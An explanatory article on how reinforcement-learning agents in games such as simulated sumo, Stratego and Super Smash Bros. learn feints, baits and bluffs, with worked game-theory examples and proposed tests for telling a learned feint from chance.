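# Feints and baits learned by game-playing AI

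## How game-playing agents learn

Some programs that learn to win games also learn to trick their opponents. They begin an attack and break it off, or draw the other player forward and step aside. In 2017 a simulated sumo wrestler at the AI company OpenAI stepped out of the way of a charging opponent at the edge of the ring. Nobody had programmed the trick, and for most of the wrestler's training, its reward depended only on the outcome of the bout. The way such programs learn largely explains how a reward for winning can produce a misleading movement.

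### Agents, rewards and returns

The method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a public introduction to the field, defines most of the basic terms. An agent is a program that plays a game. At each step it receives an observation, which may leave out part of what is going on, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation.

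In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) had two programs play a kind of football on a four-by-five grid. A player can move north, south, east or west, or stand still. The players occupy different squares and one of them has the ball, so there are 760 possible arrangements (20 × 19 × 2). A policy for this game therefore fits in a table with 760 rows, each containing five probabilities, one for each action. A simulated body whose joints can take any angle has too many possible positions for a table, so its policy is a neural network, a long formula that computes the probabilities from the observation. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means changing them.

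What training tries to make large is the reward, a number that the agent receives as the game goes on. In Littman's football a goal is worth one point. One complete run of play, from the starting position to the end, is an episode. The total reward over an episode is the return, and most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), the paper with the sumo wrestler, sets γ at 0.995. A reward 200 steps away is then multiplied by 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.367, so a win worth 1000 points at that distance adds about 367 to the return. Littman used 0.9, which reduces the value of a goal only ten moves away to about 35% of the original.

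Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience, since an endless sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value. But it also affects how agents play. Littman points out that one can read γ as the chance that the game continues after the current move, which makes an early win better than a late one. Without discounting, the best policy in many games would put off every risky action forever. The size of the discount matters especially for tricks, because a feint takes time and its first half scores nothing. With γ at 0.995, a delay of 20 steps reduces the value of a win by a little under a tenth, which a modest improvement in the odds of winning can offset.

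### Policy gradients and PPO

The policy starts out more or less random. A policy gradient method improves it by playing many episodes and then adjusting its parameters to make actions that led to higher returns more probable and those that led to lower returns less probable. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a later chapter of the same introduction, describes this as the whole idea behind the method.

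Whether a return counts as high depends on the return expected in that position. Suppose a wrestler wins 40% of its bouts from a certain position. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the expected return there is 0.4. When the wrestler steps left and goes on to win, the return exceeds the expectation by 0.6, and the update makes that step slightly more probable in that position. When it steps left and loses, the return falls short by 0.4, and the update makes the step less probable. If stepping left leads to a win half the time, these differences average +0.1 (half of 0.6 minus half of 0.4), so the step gradually becomes more probable over many bouts. The difference between the actual and expected return is called the advantage. In practice, a second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates the expected return.

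This calculation ignores why the step worked, so the update is the same whether the opponent was clumsy or lunged at the place the wrestler had just left. As Bansal and colleagues note, methods of this kind need no explicit model of the world, including the other player.

The updates are noisy because each one credits an action with everything that followed it, including luck and the effects of quite different actions later in the bout. Using many samples reduces this noise, and Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 samples of play for every round of updates. The policy explores only by sampling from its own probabilities, so it can reinforce an action only after the action has happened by chance. Because the policy usually becomes less random as training proceeds, it can get stuck in a habit that is decent but far from the best.

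Another difficulty is how far to move at each update. The advantages come from games that the old policy played, and they are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same batch of games often changed the policy so much as to wreck it. Their proximal policy optimization, or PPO, puts a brake on this. For each action in the batch it takes the ratio r between the action's new probability and its old one, and then maximises the average of the smaller of two quantities:

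r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

A is the advantage, and "clip" keeps r between the two bounds. If ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 10% turned out better than expected, raising its probability improves the score only until it reaches 12%. If the action turned out worse than expected, lowering its probability improves the score only until it reaches 8%. The updated policy then plays a new batch of games, and the process repeats from the new probabilities.

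Clipping makes a large difference. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor another penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because on one task training left the policy far below where it had started. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that even with clipping, a new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and its code stops an update early when that happens. PPO still spread quickly, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms of its type. Researchers also used PPO to train the sumo wrestler.

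### Games with an opponent

So far the other player has been part of the scenery. The standard theory of reinforcement learning did treat it that way: it assumed a world with fixed rules of response, in which no other agent adapts. A Markov game drops the assumption. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions together, and a reward for each player. Grid football is a Markov game, and so is a wrestling bout in a physics simulator. (Mathematicians had studied the same object since the early 1950s under the name of stochastic games.)

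A two-player game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes both players' interests, and one is trained to raise it while the other is trained to lower it. Many contests are close to zero-sum but not exactly so. In the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues, for example, both wrestlers received the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat.

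An opponent changes what counts as a good policy. In a world without other adapting agents, there is always a best policy that never randomises and takes the best action in each state. Such a policy can fail badly against an opponent who moves at the same time. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock can be beaten every time by paper. Littman shows the same problem in grid football, where a defender stands in the way of an attacker with the ball. If the attacker's choice is fixed, a clever defender can block it indefinitely. The attacker can be sure of an eventual opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

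In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that his work on Markov games began with a video game called "sumo", designed by his mentor David Ackley. He saw that Q-learning, the leading method of the day, could not produce a good strategy for it, because a player needs some random behaviour to "fake out the opponent". Q-learning estimates the value of each action and always takes the best one. A policy gradient method doesn't have this limitation because it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

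### Self-play

An agent learns most from an opponent of about its own strength, against whom a slightly better action shows up in the results. If the opponent wins every bout, every return is as bad as expected, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy gradient has almost nothing to reinforce. The same problem arises if the opponent loses every bout. For example, a simulated humanoid with an untrained policy falls within a few steps, so beating it takes hardly any skill and no tricks.

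Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opposition automatically improves as it does. Bansal and colleagues call this a natural curriculum and argue that it lets agents develop behaviour far more complex than the game itself. Their example is Go, which has very simple rules but takes complex strategies to win. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach through Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced play beyond human expertise in every case.

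Self-play has a well-known weakness. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, winning at every stage while cycling through the same three moves. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual remedy of drawing opponents from the whole history of training, so that a new policy has to cope with old tricks as well as recent ones. Some versions favour the past opponents that the current agent finds hardest to beat.

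It is now less clear how serious this weakness is in practice. For a decade, many researchers held that plain policy gradient methods in self-play were unsound for games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, and they built elaborate alternatives with better mathematical guarantees. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using 7000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. They measured how much each trained policy would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. The specialised methods did not outperform PPO and related methods. These were board and dice games without bodies or reaction times, so the result does not directly carry over to wrestling, but it removes one reason to think that an agent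 trained with plain PPO must play naively.

### Scripted and learned players

Computer opponents used tricks long before agents could learn them. A designer of a fighting game can write a rule that makes a character raise its fist, wait a third of a second and then kick. Players may find the trick convincing, and it may even win, but the designer thought of it, chose the delay and decided when it should happen.

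Littman compared the two kinds of player in a game of football. He wrote one player by hand, with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking, and it won 99.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. He then tested it against players that had learned. One of them, trained by Q-learning against another learner of the same design, beat the hand-built player in 76.3% of completed games. Littman inspected the winner and found that it had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against those particular rules. Another player, trained by the same method against random play, won only 26.1% of completed games against the hand-built player.

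Littman then froze each learned player and trained a fresh challenger to beat it. The player with the 76.3% record did not win a single game against its challenger, because its attack was fixed and every fixed attack in this game can be countered perfectly. A player trained by Littman's own method, which allows random choices, had only roughly broken even against the hand-built rules (53.7%), but it still won 37.5% of its games against its challenger. Success against one opponent can therefore be a poor measure of skill. Similarly, a learned trick may fit the habits of a single training partner and fail against anyone else. The policies of OpenAI's simulated athletes were at first so closely tailored to particular opponents that they failed against new ones.

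People also shape players that learn, by choosing the rules, the body, the observations and the reward, and often by giving some early help. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* explains that its wrestlers and other agents at first received rewards for such things as standing and moving forward, which the researchers then reduced to zero until only winning and losing counted. It lists faking among the skills the agents learned, along with tackling and ducking. OpenAI says it prefers this approach because, when designers build a task for each skill, behaviour can become only as complex as the problems they manage to pose.

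An observer can tell whether a scripted character's movement is a trick by reading the script, but has to judge a learned policy's movement from the play. The policy consists of many parameters, and none of them is labeled "feint".

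## What counts as a feint or a bait

Fencers and soldiers had names for misleading movements long before programs learned to make any, and their words are a good place to start.

A feint is a movement that looks like the start of one action, made so that the opponent responds to that action while a different one follows. British Fencing's *Glossary of Common Terms in Fencing* defines a feint as a threatening movement of the blade meant to provoke a parry or similar response. NBC Olympics' list of fencing terms adds that the reaction should create an opening for a genuine attack. The US Department of Defense uses the word for an attack that makes contact with the enemy to deceive them about where or when the main attack will happen.

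A bait is a position or movement that offers a seemingly safe opening, so that the opponent advances or attacks and the agent can punish them. Fencers call this an invitation, which the fencing club Salle Dublin defines as a line (a region of the target) that a fencer deliberately leaves open to encourage an attack.

A bluff is play that misrepresents a fact the opponent can't see, such as a card or the rank of a piece. The fact is already settled when the bluff begins.

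One way to classify a trick is to ask what true sentence would have saved the opponent. For a feint it might be "the punch is going to the other side", for a bait "if you step in there you will be thrown", and for a bluff "that piece is weak". Some tricks need more than one sentence. Cavalry who pretend to flee and then turn on their pursuers mislead them about both what the cavalry will do next and whether it is safe to follow.

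### A test for learned tricks

The fencing and military definitions depend on purpose: the fencer means to provoke a parry. Whether a trained agent has beliefs or intentions at all is a separate question. For a learned feint or bait, four conditions can stand in for purpose:

1. The movement resembles the start of another action, or offers an apparent opening.
2. The opponent responds to that appearance.
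3. The response raises the agent's chance of success.
4. After further training, the agent stops making the movement once opponents no longer respond to it.

Resemblance is the easiest condition to judge by eye, but it is also the easiest to see where none exists. Human viewers may take a dropped shoulder for the start of a punch, but the opponent may be a network that doesn't use shoulder position. A stricter check is to train a small predictor on recorded play to predict, from the movement so far, which action the agent will complete. If the predictor gives an 80% probability to a push to the left just before the agent breaks off and goes right, the movement did look like a push to the left.

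Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, build feints out of pieces of real punches, so that a feint resembles a real attack but is only half finished. They divide a punch into a stretch towards the opponent, the contact that scores, and the return to guard. They note that a feint earns nothing on its own, and they judge it by whether the attack that follows scores. That matches the requirement of a higher chance of success, though a follow-up attack can also score for reasons unrelated to the feint.

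Experimenters can separate these reasons in a simulator, because they can restart a bout from exactly the same position as many times as they like. Suppose a wrestler leans left and then pushes right. The experimenter saves the position just before the lean and plays it out 1000 times with the lean and 1000 times without it. In this invented example, the opponent shifts its weight to the left in 70% of the replays with the lean, and the wrestler wins 55%. Without the lean, the figures are 40% and 45%. The lean evidently draws a response and helps the wrestler win. The ten-point difference in wins is about four and a half times its standard error, but with only 100 replays of each kind, it could plausibly be due to chance.

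The gain might still have nothing to do with the opponent's response, because leaning left might give the wrestler a better stance for pushing right. This can be tested with another set of replays in which the wrestler leans but the opponent's network receives the observations it would have had if the wrestler had stayed upright. If the win rate drops back to 45%, the lean worked by changing what the opponent saw. If it stays at 55%, the lean worked by improving the wrestler's stance, and the opponent's shift didn't matter.

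The condition about further training tests why the agent keeps making a movement, which replays alone can't show. The experimenter continues training the agent against opponents that ignore the lean and counts how often the lean occurs. A control run of the same length, against opponents that still respond, shows whether the lean would have faded anyway. The result is informative only if the lean has a disadvantage, such as lost time or balance. Without one, a policy gradient does not push the agent to drop the feint, which may persist long after it has stopped working.

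Published reports of learned feints seldom check more than the first two conditions. They usually offer a video clip and a description of a movement that looks like an attack and an opponent who appears to fall for it. Even a genuine clip may not show whether the movement won the bout, or whether the agent would have made it anyway. The problem is wider than feints. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of which had never been written up before. They observe that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly share it as anecdotes.

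### Hard cases

A plain dodge is not a bait. British Fencing has a separate term, "avoidance", for ducking or sidestepping to avoid a hit. The dodger reacts to an attack already under way, and the attacker has misjudged nothing, except perhaps the dodger's speed. When the sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring, the sidestep was part of a bait only if standing there had made the opponent more likely to charge. An experimenter could check this by moving the wrestler a metre inwards and comparing how often the opponent charges.

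Random jitter can resemble the start of almost any action. A policy that samples its actions will twitch, especially early in training, and an opponent may occasionally react. Over many replays, these reactions should help the agent about as often as they hurt it. If one particular twitch helps more often than it hurts, training will tend to make it more frequent, and it becomes a feint. Feinting also differs from being unpredictable. If an attacker goes left or right with equal probability and gives no sign beforehand, a well-informed opponent's estimate stays at 50–50. A feint shifts that estimate to something like 80–20 in favour of the wrong side.

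Kiting, a video-game tactic in which a character with a ranged weapon retreats from a pursuer and stops now and then to shoot, is harder to classify. According to Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, it was an early exercise for OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy each other's base. The bot had to kill a human-controlled hero on a circular island without dying. Humans at first avoided it easily because they moved in ways it had not met in training. The researchers then made heroes in training randomly move faster or slower, or briefly lose the ability to walk, and the bot began to beat humans regularly.

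Kiting in this exercise works through range and speed, and doesn't require a false appearance. Suppose both characters run at 300 units a second, the archer stands still for half a second to shoot, and the pursuer can strike from 150 units away. The pursuer gains 150 units during each shot. If the chase starts with a gap of 600 units, the archer gets three shots in before the pursuer comes within reach, even if the pursuer understands the tactic perfectly.

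The condition about further training is misleading here. An archer has no reason to retreat when nobody pursues it, so its retreats would disappear once opponents stopped following, just as a bait would. A sacrifice would be better evidence of a bait. If the archer gives up distance it could have kept, and this leads the pursuer to keep chasing when it would do better to turn back, the archer is offering a false opening. Ordinary kiting doesn't meet this test, but a policy could drift from kiting into baiting without any sharp change in how it looks on screen.

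An attack begun in earnest and then abandoned looks exactly like a feint. British Fencing lists the term "open eyes" for starting a movement without knowing how it will finish and relying on reflexes to find the right ending. A policy that picks a new action at every step can always behave this way. Replaying the attack against an opponent that ignores the opening movement can separate the two cases. If the agent carries the attack through in 95 replays out of 100, the attack was genuine and the agent changed course because the opponent blocked, whereas if it breaks off in 95 out of 100, the opening movement was a feint.

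Many cases will fall between a feint and a real attack, in human fencing as well as in learned play. *Why Do We Feint?*, a fencing coach's article on Coaches Compendium, asks why anyone should parry an attack that can't hit. A good feint therefore contains a real threat, and if the opponent ignores it, the fencer may go on and score. For such movements, reporting how often the agent follows through makes more sense than labeling each one a feint or not.

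Moving an army out of sight is concealment, not a feint. In a strategy game where each side sees only the ground near its own units, the army may catch the opponent badly out of place when it reappears. But the opponent saw no movement that looked like a different action. The army would be feinting if it first showed itself in the north, drew the defenders there, and then slipped away to attack in the south. This distinction matters for claims about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

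A team can also send one member forward as a decoy. If the enemy takes the decoy for the main attack, it is a feint, and if the enemy takes it for an easy kill, it is a bait. Either way, the relevant chance of success is the team's, since the decoy may well die. Whether training can produce such a decoy depends on how the team shares its rewards. Synced describes a setting called "team spirit" in OpenAI's later five-player system, which runs from 0, where each hero counts only its own reward, to 1, where each counts the team's average. Suppose a decoy loses 1 point by dying and each of its four teammates gains 1 point as a result, so the team's average is 0.6. The decoy's reward is then −1 at a team spirit of 0, so training discourages the sacrifice, but it rises to zero at 0.625 and +0.6 at 1. OpenAI raised the setting from 0 to 1 during training.

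### DeepNash's bluffs

The best-known learned bluffs outside poker come from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent sees where a piece stands but normally learns its rank only when it fights. The higher rank usually wins, but there are exceptions. For example, the Spy, the weakest piece, defeats the 10 if the Spy attacks first. DeepMind's agent DeepNash learned the game from scratch by playing against itself. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, report that it won 84% of its matches against expert human players on the online platform Gravon.

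In one game DeepNash used an unidentified Scout, a piece of rank 2, to chase an 8. A piece that chases an 8 should be able to beat it, and only a 9 or a 10 can. DeepNash had already lost its single 9, so its human opponent concluded that the pursuer was most likely the 10. The human then tried to bait it into an ambush by the Spy. The Spy would have beaten a 10, but it lost to the Scout. By risking a minor piece, DeepNash removed the only piece, apart from the immobile Bombs, that could defeat its 10 without being lost in the exchange.

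The human player was right that the Scout would keep chasing the 8 but wrong about what the piece was. This was therefore a bluff and not a feint, although it consisted entirely of movement. Speed played no part, because the players take turns and more time to think would not have revealed the Scout's rank. The disguise depended on the Scout moving only one square at a time. Only a Scout can cross several squares in one turn, so a single long move would have revealed what it was.

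Slow games can contain feints too. In one opening in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with no hidden pieces, a player seems to be keeping the rook on its side of the board and then swings it across. The opponent has plenty of time to think but has already arranged pieces against the wrong plan. A feint must draw a response that the opponent can't undo in time, and in shogi undoing it may take several moves.

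The 2022 DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also describes negative bluffs, in which a strong piece passes for a weaker one, and some more complicated cases. It treats "bluffing" and "deception" as a human observer's interpretation of the play. This caution is reasonable because DeepNash did not explicitly estimate its opponent's hidden pieces or what the opponent believed. The examples come from single games, so they show that a bluff looked plausible and that the opponent's response hurt the opponent, but they can't show how often the bluffs worked or whether DeepNash would have stopped using them against opponents who no longer believed them.

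A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, includes a network that could be used to measure a bluff more directly. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Its belief network predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from everything visible so far. An experimenter could run such a network before and after a chase to see how much the predicted probability that the chasing piece is a 10 had risen.

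The network learned from self-play, so the figure would describe a player used to Ataraxos's own style. A human might draw a different conclusion from the same chase. The figure would also take account of bluffing. If chasing pieces are 10s three times in four and Scouts the rest of the time, an opponent who believes there is a 75% chance that the piece is a 10 has made no error. The bluff still works whenever the piece is a Scout and that opponent sensibly plays as if it were a 10.

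## Why a well-timed movement can mislead

A feint is revealed within moments, as soon as the real action begins, whereas a hidden card can stay hidden until the end of a game. A feint therefore works only if the opponent responds before it can tell which action is coming and cannot take the response back in time.

The first condition depends on reaction delay, the time between an event and a player's first response to it. The second is commitment, which means the player has begun an action and can no longer stop or change it in time. A goalkeeper in mid-dive and a fencer in mid-lunge are both committed.

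Suppose a strike lands 0.5 seconds after it starts and a parry takes 0.2 seconds. The defender has to begin the parry by the 0.3-second mark. A defender with a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds can use only what was visible in the first 0.05 seconds. If a strike and a feint look alike for the first 0.1 seconds, this defender has to guess. A defender with a delay of 0.033 seconds can use the first 0.267 seconds and doesn't need to guess. The attacker can make the faster defender guess too by making the two movements look alike for longer, which has the same effect as slowing the defender down.

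### A charge at the edge of the ring

The following example is invented, but it shows how the two conditions combine. A wrestler charges at 2 metres per second towards an opponent who is standing at the edge of the ring. The opponent steps aside. The charger takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. With v for speed, τ (tau) for reaction delay and a for braking, the distance he needs to stop is:

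vτ + v²/2a = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m

If the charger is less than 0.9 metres from the edge when the sidestep begins, he goes over. But the sidestep takes 0.3 seconds, and a charger at full speed covers 0.6 metres in that time, so an opponent who starts when the charger is any closer than that gets hit. The trick works only if it begins when the charger is between 0.6 and 0.9 metres away, and he crosses that stretch in 0.15 seconds.

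Dividing the distances by the speed gives the length of this window directly. If s is the duration of the sidestep, the window is:

τ + v/2a − s = 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.15 seconds

The first term is the reaction delay and the second is the commitment from momentum. Neither is long enough on its own to cover a sidestep of 0.3 seconds. A charger with no reaction delay can stop within 0.5 metres. Any sidestep early enough to be safe leaves him room to stop, and he can beat a later one by running straight on. The sidestep then works only if the opponent can complete it in less than 0.25 seconds. A charger who could stop instantly but needed 0.2 seconds to react would be just as safe against the 0.3-second sidestep.

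Simulated wrestlers may react within a single step of the simulation, so a trick like the one OpenAI's wrestler learned probably works mainly because of the opponent's momentum. The window in this example lasts 0.275 seconds at 3 metres per second and disappears at 0.8 metres per second, so a bait that makes the opponent charge harder also makes the sidestep easier to time.

### Strike or feint

The charger can also slow down if he expects a sidestep, and an opponent who expects him to slow down may have no reason to step aside. What each should do depends on what the other is likely to do, and a second invented example makes this precise.

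An attacker begins a movement that may turn into a strike or a feint. The defender either commits to stopping a strike or waits. The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only the attacker's payoff.

| | Defender commits | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker strikes** | −1 | +1 |
| **Attacker feints** | +1 | −0.2 |

A defender who commits to a block stops a strike, but is open to the attack that follows if the movement was a feint. If the defender waits instead, a strike lands, while an attacker who feinted loses only a little time and balance.

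If the attacker always strikes, the defender will always commit. If the attacker always feints, the defender will always wait. The attacker does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of a strike. The attacker's average payoff is then:

- against a defender who commits: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p
- against a defender who waits: p − 0.2(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2

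The defender will pick whichever is lower, so the attacker's best choice is the p that makes them equal. That gives 3.2p = 1.2, or p = 0.375. The attacker should strike 37.5% of the time and feint 62.5%, for an average of +0.25 per exchange whatever the defender does. By the same calculation, the defender should commit 37.5% of the time. These strategies form an equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

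Without the feint, the attacker can only strike, the defender always commits, and the payoff is −1. The feint therefore adds 1.25 points per exchange, but successful feints account for only part of that gain. In 1000 exchanges at equilibrium, about 234 feints meet a defender who commits, and about 234 strikes meet a defender who waits. Another 141 strikes are blocked, and 391 feints achieve nothing. Half of the attacker's successes are therefore plain strikes, which get through because the defender waited in case of a feint. Anyone who judged the tactic by counting successful feints would miss these strikes, and might also conclude from the 391 failures that the attacker feints too much.

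The defender in this example knows exactly how often the attacker feints. The opening movement still leads to the wrong response in many exchanges, because the defender has to choose before a feint looks any different from a real attack.

If the defender can always tell a strike from a feint in time, it will commit against every strike and wait against every feint, so the attacker's best payoff falls to −0.2. The attacker may still feint, but only because it loses less from a failed feint than from a blocked strike.

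In a middle case, the defender recognises the movement in time in a fraction d of exchanges and has to guess in the rest. Solving the game again gives the attacker an average payoff of 0.25 − 0.75d until d reaches 0.6, where it levels off at −0.2. The payoff is zero at d = 1/3, so an attacker that can hold back without penalty should stop attacking once d exceeds a third, even though the defender is still guessing in almost two exchanges out of three. A modest improvement in reaction speed could therefore make a tactic disappear.

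### Feints in computed play

Real movements give both players far more than two options. Wampler, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games*, solved games of this kind for animated human figures playing tag and fighting with swords. Liu and Peng call the paper the first work they know of to mention feints, although they describe its game as boxing.

Wampler and colleagues treated each contest as a zero-sum Markov game and computed good play in advance, rather than having the characters learn by trial and error. They took the possible movements from recordings of human motion and joined them into a graph showing which movement could follow which. At each decision, both characters simultaneously chose where in this graph they would be a quarter to a third of a second later. Neither could respond to the other's choice until that interval was over.

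The computer estimated the long-term value of each situation, assuming both sides would play as well as possible. It then used those values to fill in a payoff table like the one above, but with many more rows and columns, and solved it for the best mixture of actions. The advance computation took about eight hours for tag and six for sword fighting, using 64 parallel processes. After that, each decision took around a hundredth of a second.

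In the game of tag, the character being chased would lead its pursuer one way and then quickly change direction. When a tackler came close, the runner often took several very quick steps, which left it free to break to either side. The solution used randomness only where it helped. At walking pace, for example, the characters moved too slowly to benefit from being unpredictable.

Each sword fighter had five attacks and a block for each one. Only one fighter could attack at a time, and the first hit ended the fight. In the computed play, fighters sometimes began one attack and switched to another. The motion graph contained no ready-made feint, but the designers had included a few attacks that could change line partway through. The solution determined when to use them.

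When Wampler and colleagues matched a sword fighter against an opponent that always chose the move that looked best in the short term, the fight often lasted only a move or two. The opponent was predictable, so the fighter knew where it would block and attacked somewhere else.

In a variation on tag, the researchers shortened the interval between decisions from 0.25 to 0.1 seconds. Players could then recover from a wrong response so quickly that feints were of little use, and their behaviour became entirely deterministic. Feints were also of little use to a giant chasing a small, quick player, because the giant moved too slowly to misdirect it.

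This comparison comes close to meeting the fourth condition for a learned feint, that the agent stops feinting once opponents no longer respond. When the researchers computed a new policy for quicker players, the feints disappeared. But the shorter interval let players both see the other's move sooner and change their own sooner, so the result can't separate the effect of reaction delay from that of commitment. The researchers reported this result only for tag.

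The rest of the evidence is qualitative. Wampler and colleagues judged the play by watching it and did not measure how much more often a character won with feints than without. Their method also covers only two players with exactly opposite goals, who both see the complete state of the game. This last restriction has the advantage of ruling out bluffs about hidden facts, so the characters could mislead each other only about what they would do next.

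### Feints without a clock

A feint can work even when the opponent isn't slow to react. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes an economic model in which reaction time plays no part. An attacker divides a force between two places, one of which matters more to it. The defender doesn't know which one, but receives an unreliable signal about where the larger share is going. It then divides a force of the same size between the two places and can't revise the decision. The defender is still committed to its choice, but the feint relies on the unreliable signal instead of a reaction delay.

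The attacker's best strategy depends on how easily it can produce a false signal. Suppose it sends 20% of its force to the less important place. Hendricks and McAfee call the signal noisy if it is then wrong more than 20% of the time, and revealing if it is wrong less than 20% of the time. The same pattern must hold for other shares below half.

When the signal is noisy, the attacker always feints, but with less than half of its force. The defender is still right to follow the signal because it is correct more often than not. Hendricks and McAfee's example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. To make the German command expect a landing at Pas de Calais, the Allies invented an army group near Dover, with inflatable tanks and rubber landing craft. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Pas de Calais after the real invasion had begun.

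When the signal is revealing, small feints achieve little. A large feint also fails if the attacker always uses one, because the defender learns to do the opposite of what the signal suggests. The attacker therefore has to randomise between putting all its force into the real attack and putting more than half of it into the feint.

When the signal is almost perfect, the defender sends three quarters of its force to the place where most of the attacker's force seems to be going. If the attacker sends its whole force there, it has an advantage of one quarter. If it instead sends slightly more than half to the wrong place as a feint, the rest meets only a quarter of the defender's force at the real target, so the advantage is again almost one quarter. The two plans work equally well, so the attacker can mix them without losing any advantage.

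American football has a similar play, the naked quarterback bootleg. The quarterback pretends to hand over the ball, then runs one way while the offensive line and the running backs all go the other. This leaves him with nobody to protect him, but he doesn't need protection if the feint works.

A more revealing signal can even help the attacker. If only one of the two places matters to the attacker, its advantage there is a half when the signal is almost useless. This advantage falls to zero when the chance of a wrong signal equals the share of the force diverted, then rises to a quarter as the signal becomes almost perfect. According to Hendricks and McAfee, this happens because the more revealing the signal is, the less force the attacker must divert to be sure of sending the wrong message.

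In the strike-or-feint example, by contrast, feinting gave no advantage against a defender who could see clearly in time. The results differ because the defender sees different things. A defender who clearly sees a sword change direction knows which attack is coming, but one who clearly sees a large army knows only where it is, and that army may be the feint. Clear observation therefore defeats a feint only if the movement itself determines what will happen next. Hendricks and McAfee's result is theoretical. They use the historical and sporting cases as illustrations and do not test the model against data.

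### Agents with slowed reactions

Computer players can react much faster than people. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. The agents read positions and movements straight from the game's memory and could choose a new action about every 33 milliseconds. After two weeks of self-play, one agent faced ranked professionals at two tournaments. In the published results against ten of these players, it scored 65 knockouts and was knocked out 36 times.

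Even a very fast player can be vulnerable once it commits to a sequence of moves. Before the self-play experiments, the researchers trained agents against the game's built-in opponent. Those that used Q-learning consistently found the same trick. The agent moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a sequence of two attacks. The first attack hit, which slightly reduced the agent's reward, but the second missed and caused the opponent to knock itself out. This looks like a bait that the agent set up by accepting the first hit. It probably worked because the built-in opponent continued its sequence regardless, though the researchers did not test that explanation. Agents trained with a policy gradient method reached similar scores without the trick, by attacking and counter-attacking in the usual way.

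In the follow-up *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) slowed the agents down by queuing each action so that it reached the game a fixed time later. A delay of 15 frames, or 250 milliseconds, matches an average person's visual reaction time. Performance in the fighting game dropped dramatically as the delay increased. The researchers also tried delays of up to 333 milliseconds in six Atari games. Scores fell significantly in all but *Ms. Pac-Man*, where results were mixed.

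A delayed agent has to choose each action before it can observe the situation in which the action will take effect. The researchers therefore added a network that predicted that situation, and the policy chose its action based on the prediction. They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, an agent without prediction lost all six of its games. One with prediction won three and lost five, and after further training with a slightly longer delay it won two and lost five.

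Prediction may also make an agent easier to fool with a feint. The network treated the opponent as part of the environment, so a movement that usually came before a kick would lead it to predict a kick. An opponent could exploit this by making the movement and then doing something else. The queue also commits the agent, because an action already in it goes ahead whatever the opponent does next. In principle, then, this set-up meets both conditions for a successful feint. Firoiu and colleagues suggested that human limits might lead agents to use more interesting strategies, but they measured rewards and wins and did not compare the tactics of fast and slow agents.

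DeepMind's AlphaStar had two kinds of delay. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that in live games about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. This delay was absent in training, so it can't have shaped what AlphaStar learned. The other delay was part of the policy, because with each action AlphaStar also chose when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes after several seconds. It could therefore react late to a surprise or miss a very short feint altogether. Slow reactions make a player easier to mislead only if it still notices the bait or feint.

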